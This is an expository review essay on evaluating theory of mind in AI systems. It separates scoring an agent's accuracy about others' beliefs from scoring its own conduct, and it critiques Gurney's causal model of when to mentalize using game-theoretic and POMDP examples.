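# Epistemic accuracy and behavioural policy as separate outcomes in evaluating the social reasoning of AI systems

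## What is being separated when social reasoning is scored?

Theory of mind is the ability to ascribe mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, to others and to use them for prediction and inference. Researchers testing an AI system for this ability can score whether it correctly infers what another person or agent believes, wants and intends, and they can separately score how it then acts towards that person or agent, since a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

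Researchers disagree about which of the two should count. In *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, a theoretical paper on when an AI system should reason about other minds at all, Gurney (2026) makes epistemic accuracy the primary outcome. Epistemic accuracy is how closely an agent's estimate of another's mental state, or of the behaviour that follows from it, matches the truth. In *Position*, a paper on tests of large language models (the text-trained systems behind chatbots), Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) instead want researchers to build and test for the ability to adapt to a partner, because a language model may predict a partner's behaviour correctly and then fail to use the prediction when it acts.

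### The false-belief task

*The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence* traces the term "theory of mind" to Premack and Woodruff, who used it for chimpanzees' ability to infer human goals. Psychologists soon adopted it for research on children, where the best-known test is the false-belief task. In the Sally-Anne version, a child watches a story acted out with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it.

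The right answer is the basket. The child knows that the marble is in the box, so to answer correctly the child must go by Sally's outdated belief rather than the marble's actual location. The task depends on an information asymmetry, meaning that agents know different things. If Sally had watched the move, both ways of answering would lead to the box, and the experimenter couldn't tell which one the child had used. Children do well on such tasks only from about the age of four, according to *Measuring Mentalizing Ability*.

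A wrong answer is hard to interpret, though. Psychologists use the term "curse of knowledge" for the way people's own knowledge biases them when they try to take the view of someone who knows less. Gurney cites work in which three-year-olds did significantly better once the experimenters removed this bias. Some of the younger children may therefore have failed because they could not set aside what they knew, rather than because they didn't understand that Sally could be mistaken.

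The task also leaves out what the child would do, which matters more here. The child only observes, and the score does not depend on whether the child would call out to Sally or quietly take the marble. Researchers who study language models have relied heavily on the Sally-Anne task and on stories built to its template, and have likewise treated the model as an observer.

### Belief, policy, payoff and regret

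Scoring conduct as well requires a few terms from game theory. The focal agent is the agent being evaluated. The target agent is the person or system whose mental state the focal agent infers. A belief is what the focal agent takes to be true of the target, and it can be a set of probabilities, such as 0.9 for Rock and 0.05 each for Paper and Scissors.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, given what it has observed. Riemer and colleagues write it as a function of the agent's history, meaning everything it has seen, done and earned so far, and they allow the function to be random. For example, "play Rock a third of the time" and "play whatever beats the opponent's last move" are both policies.

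Payoffs are what each combination of actions is worth to each agent. Together they form the payoff structure, which determines whether a setting is one of conflict, coordination or cooperation. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, a win is worth +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given a belief about what the other player will do. Under the belief above, Paper has an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, because it beats Rock and loses to Scissors. Rock beats Scissors and loses to Paper, so its expected payoff is 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. Scissors beats Paper and loses to Rock, so its expected payoff is 0.05 − 0.9 = −0.85. The best response is therefore Paper. This calculation requires both a belief about the other player and the payoff structure, and an agent with an accurate belief can still get the payoffs wrong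 or never do the calculation.

Regret is the payoff the best policy against a given partner would have earned, minus the payoff the agent earned. Over T rounds, it is the sum of r*ₜ − rₜ, where r*ₜ is the best policy's payoff in round t and rₜ is the agent's.

Suppose a player faces an opponent who plays Rock a hundred times in a row. After a few rounds the player correctly predicts Rock every time, but still chooses Rock, Paper and Scissors equally often. The player wins about a third of the rounds, ties a third and loses a third, for an average payoff of zero. Playing Paper throughout would have earned 1 per round, so the regret is about 1 per round, or 100 over the whole game, even though nearly all the predictions were correct. Riemer and colleagues started from this case after several openly available language models had behaved in roughly this way.

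Playing the three moves equally often is a poor policy for this player because it makes no use of a prediction the player already has. A player who knew nothing about the opponent could reasonably choose it, since it is the Nash equilibrium of the game (a combination of policies from which neither player gains by departing alone) and guarantees an average of zero against any opponent. The case is clean because this player lacks no information about the opponent.

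A player can also do well without an accurate belief about the opponent. A second player, who always plays Paper out of habit and without considering the opponent, has zero regret against an opponent who always plays Rock. Against an opponent who always plays Scissors, the same habit produces a regret of 2 per round, because the player loses every round when it could have won. Good results against one opponent are therefore weak evidence that a player has inferred anything about that opponent.

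Epistemic accuracy and policy differ in what the evaluator compares the output with. Epistemic accuracy is scored against a fact about the target, and policy is scored against the payoff that the focal agent could have had. The two can therefore be separated even though answering a test question is trivially an action, as when a language model writes "Sally will look in the basket". The distinction does not depend on what is inside the agent and what is outside it.

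### The distinction in psychology

Psychologists arrived at a related separation from a different problem, which was that they could not tell what the single score from their tasks measured. In *The cognitive basis of mindreading* (mindreading is another name for theory of mind), Apperly complains that the common tasks combine or confound several processes. He distinguishes inferring what someone thinks, storing that information, and using it to predict or explain what the person does or says. A participant in a typical task has to infer a mental state and then either report it or predict behaviour from it, and the score does not show where an error occurred.

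Brain injuries offer some evidence that the parts can fail separately. Apperly describes a patient, WBA, who had a stroke in the right frontal part of the brain. WBA seemed able to reason about other people's false beliefs when the task made his own knowledge of the right answer less prominent, but on standard tasks he mostly answered from his own point of view. In a later study, WBA and a patient with a similar injury played a card game. They made self-centred errors when judging which card their opponent wanted, and fewer errors when judging which card they needed themselves. Two patients with damage nearer the middle of the frontal lobe showed the reverse pattern. The study had only four patients and concerned the control of interference between points of view, which is only one ingredient of theory of mind. Still, it comes close to the Rock player's predicament, because it suggests that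 a person can do better at tracking an opponent than at working out their own next move, or the reverse.

Healthy adults show a milder version of this. They have theory of mind, but *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence* notes that they sometimes fail to use it when their perspective differs from the other person's or when they know something the other person doesn't.

Apperly's *What is "theory of mind"?* (2012) helps explain why the field was slow to take this seriously. Apperly identifies three approaches implicit in research practice, which focus on concepts, cognitive processes and individual differences. On the first approach, a false-belief task shows whether a child has the concept of belief, so researchers have no reason to ask whether the child will use it on a given occasion. The other two approaches do give them reason to ask, but Apperly complains that researchers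 using one approach often adopt assumptions from another without checking whether they fit.

Clinicians had a practical reason to separate social reasoning from its everyday use, because some children pass laboratory tests but struggle in the playground. *Explicit vs. applied theory of mind competence* (Hutchins et al., 2016) compared three age-matched groups of boys on laboratory-type tasks ("explicit") and on a measure closer to everyday life ("applied"). Typically developing participants scored near the ceiling on both, and autistic participants scored near the floor on both. Participants with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) scored high on the explicit measure but low on the applied one. The researchers concluded that children with ADHD can solve laboratory tasks but fail to apply that competence in real situations.

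Studies differ on whether autistic children show a gap between explicit theory of mind and applied skills. Rosello, Berenguer and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind Profiles in Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder*, studied 52 autistic children without intellectual disability and 37 typically developing children. The more able of two autistic subgroups did about as well as the typically developing children on a verbal test of explicit theory of mind, but their mothers rated their applied skills lower on questionnaires. Hutchins and colleagues had found low scores on both measures in autistic children.

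The mother's questionnaire that clinicians use to measure application covers months of ordinary life. Rosello and colleagues point out that motivation, self-control and the physical setting all affect applied competence, so a low score may reflect any of these. The clinical contrast shows that a laboratory score can overstate what a person does with theory of mind in daily life, but it does not isolate a policy as regret against a known opponent does.

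### Rival vocabularies

Researchers on language models borrowed the clinical terms and changed their meaning. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, cite Hutchins and colleagues for the contrast between explicit and applied theory of mind, but their test consists of questions about short stories. In one story, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket, unaware that the crisps are mouldy. The explicit question is whether Mary knows about the mould, and the applied questions are whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, likewise define explicit theory of mind as recognising a mental state, and applied theory of mind as using it to predict behaviour, anticipate consequences or evaluate actions.

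Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Overmark and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes spectatorial theory of mind, which is only predicting what others will do, from planning theory of mind, which is choosing actions to change what others think. Its task requires a player to infer someone's beliefs and desires and then persuade that person to act differently.

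These pairs differ most clearly in how they classify a prediction of the target's next action, though they sound interchangeable.

| Terms | Used by | First term covers | Second term covers | Predicting the target's next action is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic accuracy / conflict behaviour | Gurney | How accurately the focal agent models the target's mental state | What the focal agent does in the conflict | A further step beyond the mental-state estimate |
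| Literal / functional | Riemer and colleagues | Predicting the target's behaviour | Adapting one's own behaviour to the target | Literal |
| Explicit / applied (clinical) | Hutchins and colleagues | Laboratory-type tasks | Theory of mind in everyday life | Explicit, when a laboratory task asks for it |
| Explicit / applied (language models) | Gu and colleagues; Saxena and colleagues | Recognising a mental state | Predicting or judging the behaviour of the person who has it | Applied |
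| Spectatorial / planning | Moore and colleagues | Predicting the target's behaviour | Acting to change the target's mental states | Spectatorial |

The Sally-Anne question, which asks where Sally will look, can be classed as either explicit or applied. Clinicians treat it as a standard explicit task. Under Saxena and colleagues' definition, it would count as applied, because it asks about Sally's behaviour and the child has to infer that from her belief.

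The second terms also differ from one another. Playing Paper against an opponent who always plays Rock is the best functional theory of mind possible in that game, but it involves no planning in Moore and colleagues' sense, because the opponent has no mental states to change. Gurney's first term is narrower than the other first terms. Gurney contrasts an accurate estimate of a mental state with a correct forecast of behaviour, because the first does not always yield the second. For example, someone who knows where Sally thinks the marble is will still mispredict her behaviour if she no longer wants it. Epistemic accuracy can conveniently cover both estimates, since a fact about the target determines whether each is correct, but an evaluator should report them separately.

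The language-model sense of "applied" is the usage most likely to mislead, because it sounds like a claim about conduct. When a model says that Mary will pay for the crisps, it has predicted what a third person will do. The model takes no action in the story and has nothing to gain or lose from Mary's choice, so there is no regret to compute. Its answer is right or wrong depending on a fact about Mary. Predicting her action is still inference, but it takes one more step than inferring what she knows. That step can be hard because it requires some understanding of what shoppers want and how they usually behave. A test of the model's own policy would have to cast it as a shop assistant who has seen the mould and record whether it warns her. A model that says Mary does not know about the mould and then expects her to report it has failed to predict another person's behaviour, which the Rock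 player did correctly.

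## Why has epistemic accuracy been proposed as the outcome?

Gurney arrived at epistemic accuracy by asking when an AI system should reason about other minds at all. His research had moved towards this question over some years, from studies of trust and decision-making in human-AI teams to formal models of theory of mind (Gurney, 2025, *Thoughts on Five Years at ICT*). Researchers had built many systems that infer beliefs and goals, but they had paid little attention to when such inference is worth the effort.

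Using theory of mind, which Gurney calls mentalizing, takes computation, and much more of it when one agent models another agent's model of it. Gurney also cites work by de Weerd and colleagues in which reasoning about what others think you think helped in unpredictable negotiations but did harm in simpler ones. To decide when mentalizing is worthwhile, a designer needs a measure of what it achieves. Gurney chose to measure how accurately the agent models its opponent rather than how it acts in the conflict, because he thinks too many other things affect its actions.

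### The causal model

Gurney proposes a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations that define each one in terms of its direct causes. He draws it as a graph with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. The model covers two agents in a single conflict. The example here is a used-car sale, in which the buyer is the focal agent and the seller knows more about the car's faults.

The model takes four variables as given and produces five more from them.

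| Variable | Status | Meaning | In the car sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict complexity (C) | Given, 0 to 1 | Number of agents, stakes and history | A large purchase between strangers |
| Information asymmetry (IA) | Given, 0 to 1 | How far the agents' information differs | Only the seller knows about the gearbox |
| Objective tractability (OT) | Given, 0 or 1 | Whether an analytical solution exists, such as a Nash equilibrium | Whether theory yields a best offer |
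| Sophistication (S) | Given, 0 to 1 | The focal agent's capacity to reason recursively, recognise the type of game and model opponents | The buyer's skill |
| Observable signals (OS) | Produced | Cues about the opponent's capacity and intentions | The seller hesitates over a question |
| Perceived opponent sophistication (PS) | Produced | The focal agent's estimate of the opponent's capacity | How shrewd the seller seems |
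| Relative sophistication (RS) | Produced | S divided by PS | The buyer's skill compared with the seller's apparent skill |
| Perceived objective tractability (POT) | Produced | The focal agent's belief that a solution exists | The buyer thinks there is a best offer |
| Accessible tractability (AT) | Produced | Whether the focal agent can derive the solution | The buyer can calculate it |

With the five produced variables, an agent can be wrong about its situation. A buyer may think that no best offer exists when one does and speculate needlessly about the seller's mind, or may trust in a solution that doesn't exist and never consider the seller's mind. An agent's estimate of its opponent starts from itself, since people tend to assume that others resemble them and then adjust. Without the noise term, Gurney's formula is PS = δS + (1 − δ)g(OS), where δ is the weight on the agent's own sophistication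 and g turns signals into an estimate.

Three pathways lead to mentalizing. On the tractability pathway, the agent cannot work out a solution or doubts that one exists. On the reasoning-depth pathway, it thinks its opponent much more or much less capable than itself. The enabling-cause pathway is information asymmetry, without which there is nothing to infer. The agent engages in mentalizing when

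λ₁·IA + λ₂·(1 − AT) + λ₃·|RS − 1| > θ_E,

where the λs are weights and θ_E is a threshold. Gurney gives no values for any of them. For illustration, set every weight and the threshold to 1. Let the buyer have IA = 0.8, AT = 0.2, S = 0.5 and PS = 0.8, so that RS is 0.625. The sum is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.375 = 1.975, and the buyer starts to think about what the seller believes.

With these numbers, the buyer would still engage if the asymmetry fell to zero and the other two terms did not change, because 0.8 + 0.375 = 1.175. Yet Gurney describes information asymmetry as a necessary precondition. He acknowledges the mismatch and notes that multiplying by the asymmetry term would fit the theory better. He keeps the sum because it is more flexible for empirical work, and leaves the choice between the two forms to later studies.

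An agent that has engaged in mentalizing then decides whether to accept the result. It accepts if λ₄·OS + λ₅·S − λ₆·C exceeds a second threshold, so strong signals and high sophistication favour acceptance and complexity counts against it. This produces three engagement states: 0 if the agent never mentalizes, 1 if it mentalizes but rejects the result, and 2 if it mentalizes and accepts it. A buyer in state 1 has formed a view of the seller's beliefs and rejected it, perhaps because the seller's signals were too weak.

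Epistemic accuracy (EA) is then a weighted mix of three ways of reasoning:

EA = w₁·f_analytical(AT) + w₂·f_ToM(RS) + w₃·f_intuitive,

plus noise, with weights that add up to 1. The analytical part depends on whether the agent can solve the conflict. The mentalizing part depends on relative sophistication. The intuitive part covers rules of thumb and feelings, and Gurney treats it as a random placeholder. In states 0 and 1 the mentalizing weight w₂ is zero, although in state 1 the discarded reasoning leaves a trace in the intuitive part. Only in state 2 do all three contribute.

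Suppose the buyer's analytical, mentalizing and intuitive parts are worth 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, accuracy is 0.04 + 0.48 + 0.10 = 0.62. Without mentalizing, and with weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, accuracy would be 0.35. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate the kind of gain that mentalizing is supposed to bring.

The graph does not include conflict behaviour, which Gurney models as depending on both epistemic accuracy and relative sophistication. A buyer may read the seller perfectly and still give in early because the seller seems so much shrewder. Gurney adds that relative sophistication alone drives behaviour when the agent does not mentalize. This fits poorly with the accuracy equation, in which analysis and intuition still give an agent in state 0 an accuracy above zero. It's unclear why that accuracy should have no effect on the agent's behaviour.

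### The arguments for accuracy

Gurney's main argument is that agents often act against what they believe, so their behaviour is a poor guide to the quality of their reasoning. A player who knows the Nash equilibrium may depart from it out of emotion or habit, and a human operator may understand exactly what an AI system can do and override it anyway. Gurney attributes the override to automation bias, which is an odd choice because the term usually means relying too much on automated advice, but the general point still holds.

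His cases all concern people, but the Rock player who predicts correctly and chooses at random shows that language models can behave similarly. But if beliefs don't determine actions, neither accuracy nor conduct is a good guide to the other, so the argument supports scoring them separately. It makes accuracy the primary score only for an evaluator who, like Gurney, wants to know whether mentalizing worked, and not for someone deciding whether to let the system negotiate.

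Gurney also argues that accuracy would give learning systems a clean loss function, the measure of error that a system is trained to reduce. Designers usually train systems with theory of mind to predict whether another agent will cooperate, defect or escalate. But a system that correctly infers that the seller believes the gearbox is failing can still mispredict the next offer, just as someone who knows Sally's belief can mispredict where she goes. Training on offers alone would then penalise the system even though it inferred the belief correctly.

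An estimate of the seller's belief is hard to score because the belief, unlike the seller's next offer, is not on record. *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind*, an earlier survey by Gurney, Marsella and colleagues, describes the mind as the most valuable variable for explaining people's actions and as one to which we have no direct access. The loss function is clean only when the true belief is fixed in advance, as in a simulation or a written story, where the designer decides what the characters believe and can score an estimate against it. With a real seller, the evaluator would have to ask about the belief or infer it from what the seller does, and both methods bring back some of the noise that Gurney wanted to avoid.

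A further argument is that engineers could optimise belief and policy separately. They could improve a system's reading of sellers and then attach a hard or generous bargaining policy without retraining the rest. Gurney also expects accuracy to carry over to coordination and cooperation, where the payoffs differ.

Relative sophistication affects both accuracy and behaviour, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of accuracy on outcomes. For example, overconfidence may lead buyers who underrate sellers to misread them and also to open with an insulting offer. An evaluator would find that buyers who misread sellers get worse deals, and might blame the misreading for a loss partly caused by the offer. In Gurney's model, relative sophistication is the only cause of behaviour besides accuracy, so the evaluator can avoid this error by comparing buyers with the same relative sophistication. The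 two scores can therefore still be separated, but they are harder to optimise independently, because any training that changes a system's estimate of its opponents' capability will shift both its accuracy and its behaviour.

### The Theory of Mind Utility

The causal model covers when an agent mentalizes and leaves the mentalizing itself to a companion paper. Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, specify a mechanism that other processes can call on when they need an estimate of someone's beliefs. ("Utility" here means a tool and has nothing to do with payoffs.)

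The mechanism builds a small, temporary graph of a situation. Its points are people, objects and states of affairs, and its links are attitudes such as belief, trust and desire. Each person also has an ordered history of what they have seen and heard. In Gurney and Marsella's example, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". If Sam has seen only the label, she believes that the bag contains chocolate. If a trusted friend told her beforehand that it contains popcorn and to ignore the label, she believes that it contains popcorn. If she has never come across the bag, she has no belief about what it contains, which Gurney and Marsella distinguish from a false belief.

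To estimate Sam's belief from her behaviour, the focal agent proposes a candidate belief consistent with her history. It scores from 0 to 1 how well the candidate explains what she does, then updates its overall confidence. It repeats this until confidence passes an upper threshold or the number of candidates reaches a limit set by its sophistication. It then returns the best candidate and the confidence. Other processes use this output to predict Sam's next action, plan and respond to her, so Gurney regards accuracy as the natural target for a system built this way.

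The confidence after n candidates with fits f₁ to fₙ is

Cₙ = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ).

For two candidates with fits of 0.6 and 0.5, this gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is also the chance that at least one of two independent events with those probabilities happens. Gurney and Marsella describe confidence as reflecting how well the procedure has accounted for the observed behaviour. A value of 0.8 makes sense as a measure of that, because the focal agent has found two decent explanations and the behaviour is therefore fairly intelligible.

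It makes much less sense as confidence in the candidate that the mechanism returns. Suppose the candidates are "Sam believes popcorn" and "Sam believes chocolate". After the first candidate, confidence is 0.6. The second explains Sam's behaviour almost as well, with a fit of 0.5, so it ought to make the focal agent less sure of the first, but confidence rises to 0.8. If these were the only two possibilities, equally likely beforehand, and the fits were the probabilities of her behaviour under each, Bayes' rule would give the popcorn candidate a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 0.55.

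Poor explanations add up in the same way. Three candidates with a fit of 0.3 each give a combined value of 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. Gurney and Marsella's demonstration uses a limit of three candidates, accepts results outright above 0.9 and rejects them below 0.5, so three poor explanations would be enough for a low-confidence acceptance.

In one of Gurney and Marsella's simulations, a wrong answer received almost the same confidence as a right one. They ran the trusted-friend case with parts of the mechanism removed. The full version returned popcorn, the right answer, with a confidence of 0.942. A version that included Sam's trust in her friend but left out the instruction to disregard the label also returned popcorn, with 0.761. A version with neither feature returned chocolate, the wrong answer, with 0.752. They ran this comparison to show that the mechanism needs at least one of the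 two features, and they don't propose using the version with neither. Still, a process that received only the confidence scores could hardly distinguish the wrong answer from the right answer at 0.761.

The companion paper describes what happens after an agent rejects its own mentalizing, which the causal model leaves vague. Gurney and Marsella call this after-effect "residue". In their example, an observer is committed to the idea that Sam believes the bag contains pickles. Every version of this idea fits badly, so the observer rejects the result, and the rejection lowers the credibility of the links behind it. On the next attempt, the observer considers other candidates and settles on popcorn. When Gurney and Marsella switched the residue off, the observer stayed with pickles in both attempts.

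### What the equations leave out

The causal model has a larger version of the confidence problem, because its accuracy equation has no term for the target's actual mental state. Suppose the buyer in the example, whose accuracy was 0.62, has concluded that the seller thinks the gearbox is sound. The seller may think so, or may know that it is about to fail. The complexity, the asymmetry and the buyer's skill could be the same in both cases, and the equation would then give 0.62 for both.

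Read charitably, Gurney's equation may describe what tends to make an agent accurate. A researcher can similarly predict students' exam results from hours of study and class size without the answer key, because someone else marks the exams. On this reading the missing term is not an error, but the equation cannot be the loss function Gurney wants, because a loss function has to measure accuracy itself. A system trained to maximise the equation's output could raise it by seeking out conflicts that are easy to solve, without learning anything about its opponents.

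The sophistication ratio has a similar gap, which this reading does not fix. Gurney calls a ratio of 1 accurate calibration, but RS = S/PS equals 1 whenever an agent thinks its opponent is its equal, even if it is wrong. For example, a buyer with a sophistication of 0.5 might face a seller whose true sophistication is 0.9. If the buyer assumes the seller is equally sophisticated, PS is 0.5 and the ratio is 1. If the buyer correctly puts the seller at 0.9, the ratio is about 0.56, which Gurney would class as miscalibrated. Even an agent that ignores every signal and projects its own sophistication onto others (δ = 1 in the equation for PS) has a ratio of 1 against every opponent, apart from noise.

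The opponent's signals should correct this. Gurney's text describes them as cues to the opponent's capacity and intentions, with each agent receiving the other's signals. But in the equation, signals depend only on complexity and asymmetry: OS = f₁(C, IA) + noise. A master negotiator and a novice selling the same car would therefore give off the same signals on average. The noise term might include the opponent's influence, but then the model doesn't explain how signals reflect the opponent's capacity and intentions, which mentalizing is meant to infer.

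Leaving out noise, the equation for perceived tractability is POT = σ(OT + α·OS − β·C + γ·S), where σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1 and S is sophistication. S always raises the agent's belief that a solution exists, so Gurney's claim that sophistication improves calibration here holds only when there is one. When there is none, a more sophisticated agent becomes more convinced that a solution exists.

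### The computational-level reply

Gurney answers complaints about missing detail by saying that he wrote the model at the computational level. The term comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated what a system computes and why from the procedure that does the computing and the hardware that runs it. Gurney specifies which variables affect which, and in what direction, but leaves the shapes of the functions, the parameters and the measurement scales to later simulations. This is a reasonable way to begin, because a theorist can claim that complexity makes a solution harder to find without specifying how much harder.

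The reply does not cover the problems above, because they concern what the model computes. No choice of curve for f₁ will make signals depend on an opponent who is not among its inputs. The reply also does not cover the problem with the confidence formula in the companion paper. Gurney and Marsella leave open how fits are scored, but they say that their theoretical commitment is to confidence that accumulates and never falls, which is the property that makes a strong rival raise confidence.

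The repairs look fairly small and could leave the three pathways as they are. Signals could depend on the opponent's sophistication, calibration could compare the perceived value with the true one, and an evaluator could score the returned belief against the target's actual belief.

Leaving the functions and weights open also means that some predictions have no definite direction. Complexity makes a conflict harder to solve, which favours mentalizing. It also counts directly against accepting the result, but it strengthens the signals, which favours acceptance. Whether a more complex conflict leads to more accepted mentalizing therefore depends on weights that nobody has estimated.

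As a next step, Gurney planned a simulation to test whether mentalizing only when the model calls for it can match the accuracy of other methods with fewer cycles of reasoning. No such test appears to have been published as of early October 2026. The simulation in the companion paper concerns the mentalizing mechanism and involves no human participants. Gurney and Marsella call it a "consistency witness", meaning that it shows their definitions can run together without contradiction, and do not offer it as empirical support.

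Researchers can test claims about when people mentalize. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (July 2026) compares people's decisions about when to watch other agents with the predictions of a separate model of how people reason about those agents' minds, and of three versions that each lack part of that model. With a single expert to watch, the full model's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.94, and at 0.91 when the expert's goal was uncertain. With two agents to watch, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.93, compared with 0.61 and 0.36, respectively, for the best of the reduced versions. Both the people and the full model concentrated on the agent whose path would be more informative for the observer's own goal. This supports the general idea that mentalizing is selective, but it does not test Gurney's pathways, and the correlations are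 about where people chose to look rather than how accurate their beliefs became.

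## When can inference about others be separated from action?

Gurney hopes that engineers could improve a system's reading of other people and then attach any bargaining policy they like. That works only if the reading and the policy are separate parts of the agent. They are separate in the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard setting in decision theory where the agent can't see the state of the world and has to act on clues about it. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, illustrate this with a robot that has a map of an office building but doesn't know which corridor it is in.

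### Belief states and policies

Kaelbling and colleagues divide a robot's controller into two parts. The state estimator keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in, and updates it after each action and observation. The policy takes the belief state and returns an action.

Their worked example has four squares in a row, with the goal in the third. The other three squares look alike, and the robot is equally likely to start in any of them. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. A wall at either end keeps it where it is. If it doesn't see the goal after this move, its belief is 0.10 for the first square and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. If it moves east again and still doesn't see the goal, its belief becomes 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot has probably been pushing against the east wall, since moving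 east from the second square would most likely have reached the goal.

The rule behind these numbers is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

Here b is the old belief and b′ the new one. T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a leads from state s to state s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the chance of observing o on arrival. The robot works out where its action could have taken it, weights each place by how well it fits the observation, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If it does this properly, the new belief is a sufficient statistic, which means that nothing else in the robot's history would add information about where it is. The robot needs the whole set of probabilities, not only the most likely square, because when it is badly lost it may do better to look for a landmark than to head for the goal.

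For social reasoning, the hidden state includes another person's mental state. The buyer of the used car might put a probability of 0.7 on the seller knowing about the gearbox, and revise it when the seller hesitates. The rule for revising the belief does not include the payoffs, so two buyers who have seen and done the same things, and who share the same assumptions, should hold the same belief about the seller even if one wants a bargain and the other wants to keep a friend. The payoffs matter only when the policy turns that belief into an offer. An evaluator can therefore check the belief without knowing what the buyer wants, and then check whether the offer makes sense given the belief. The player who predicts Rock but still plays at random passes only the first check.

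### One belief in three games

That player is irrational because it fails to use what it knows, but accuracy and payoff can also diverge for an agent that always chooses the best response to its belief. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates, and consider three games, each played once.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together. Hunting stag yields 4 if the other joins and 0 if not, while catching a hare alone always yields 3. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Going straight yields 4 if the other swerves and 0 if not, while swerving yields 3 if the other swerves and 1 if not. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

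Suppose that the true value of p is 0.7. One player estimates it at 0.6 and another at 0.8, so they are equally wrong.

| Game | Expected payoffs | Best response | Player who estimates 0.6 | Player who estimates 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Stag 4p; hare 3 | Stag if p > 0.75 | Hare, worth 3 | Stag, worth 2.8 |
| Chicken | Straight 4p; swerve 1 + 2p | Straight if p > 0.5 | Straight, worth 2.8 | Straight, worth 2.8 |
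| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect 1 + 4p; cooperate 3p | Defect at every p | Defect, worth 3.8 | Defect, worth 3.8 |

Only the estimate of 0.8 lowers the expected payoff, and only in the stag hunt, where it falls from 3 to 2.8. A much worse estimate can leave that payoff at 3. A player who put p at 0.1 would also catch the hare, although the error is six times as large. In chicken, the same player would swerve and get 2.4 instead of 2.8.

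An error reduces a rational player's payoff only when the threshold lies between the estimate and the truth. In the stag hunt, the loss is then four times the distance from the truth to the threshold, so it can never exceed four times the error. In chicken it can never exceed twice the error, and in the prisoner's dilemma it is always zero. A small error can therefore cause only a small loss, but a player who loses nothing may still have a very inaccurate belief.

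An evaluator who scores only payoffs in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma learns nothing about what a rational player believes. With repeated play, the evaluator can learn something about those beliefs, because the other player can respond to earlier rounds.

### What an action reveals about a belief

If a hunter wants the highest payoff and chooses sensibly, she will catch the hare only if she puts p at 0.75 or lower. An observer could narrow this range by changing the game. If she hunts stag when a hare is worth only 2, where the threshold is 0.5, her estimate must lie between 0.5 and 0.75. But the observer has assumed what she wants and that she chooses well. A hunter who prefers hare to stag would also have caught the hare in the first game, even if she were certain that her partner would join.

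Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a strong version of this point. They treat a person's policy as the product of a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases, so it also contains the effects of false beliefs. Even if an observer knows the policy perfectly, every reward function is compatible with it, because one possible planner produces that policy whatever the person wants.

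Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not rule out absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and by this measure absurd explanations are among the simplest. For example, the person may want nothing and just act this way, may want exactly to do each thing they do, or may want the reverse and pick the worst option every time. Once the policy is known, a programmer can write each of these in a few extra lines. A sensible explanation also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the person has the opposite goals and chooses actions that work against them. A seller who drops the price may want money and fear that the buyer will leave, or may want to lose money and choose badly.

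These results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic steps briefly, which seems a mild condition. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are much longer than the absurd ones, because human biases are so intricate. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation alone cannot supply. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives.

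This is less of a problem for experimenters, who set the payoffs and so don't have to infer them, though they still have to assume that the player cares only about those payoffs. But the problem limits what an evaluator can claim after watching a system in an ordinary conversation or negotiation, where nobody has fixed its aims.

Behaviour doesn't always show whether someone attributed a mental state. Gurney describes a task in which people respond faster when a figure on the screen sees the same dots they do. Psychologists long took this as evidence that people automatically adopt the figure's perspective. Later studies found the same speed advantage when the figure was replaced with an arrow, which has no perspective to adopt.

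### Better prediction without better control

Engineers have found a similar gap in systems that deal with physical surroundings. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns a model that predicts the results of its actions and uses it to plan. Designers usually train the model to predict accurately, hoping that this will lead to better plans. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) questioned this approach in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They used the term "objective mismatch" for the problem that designers optimise one quantity to improve another, which may not improve with it.

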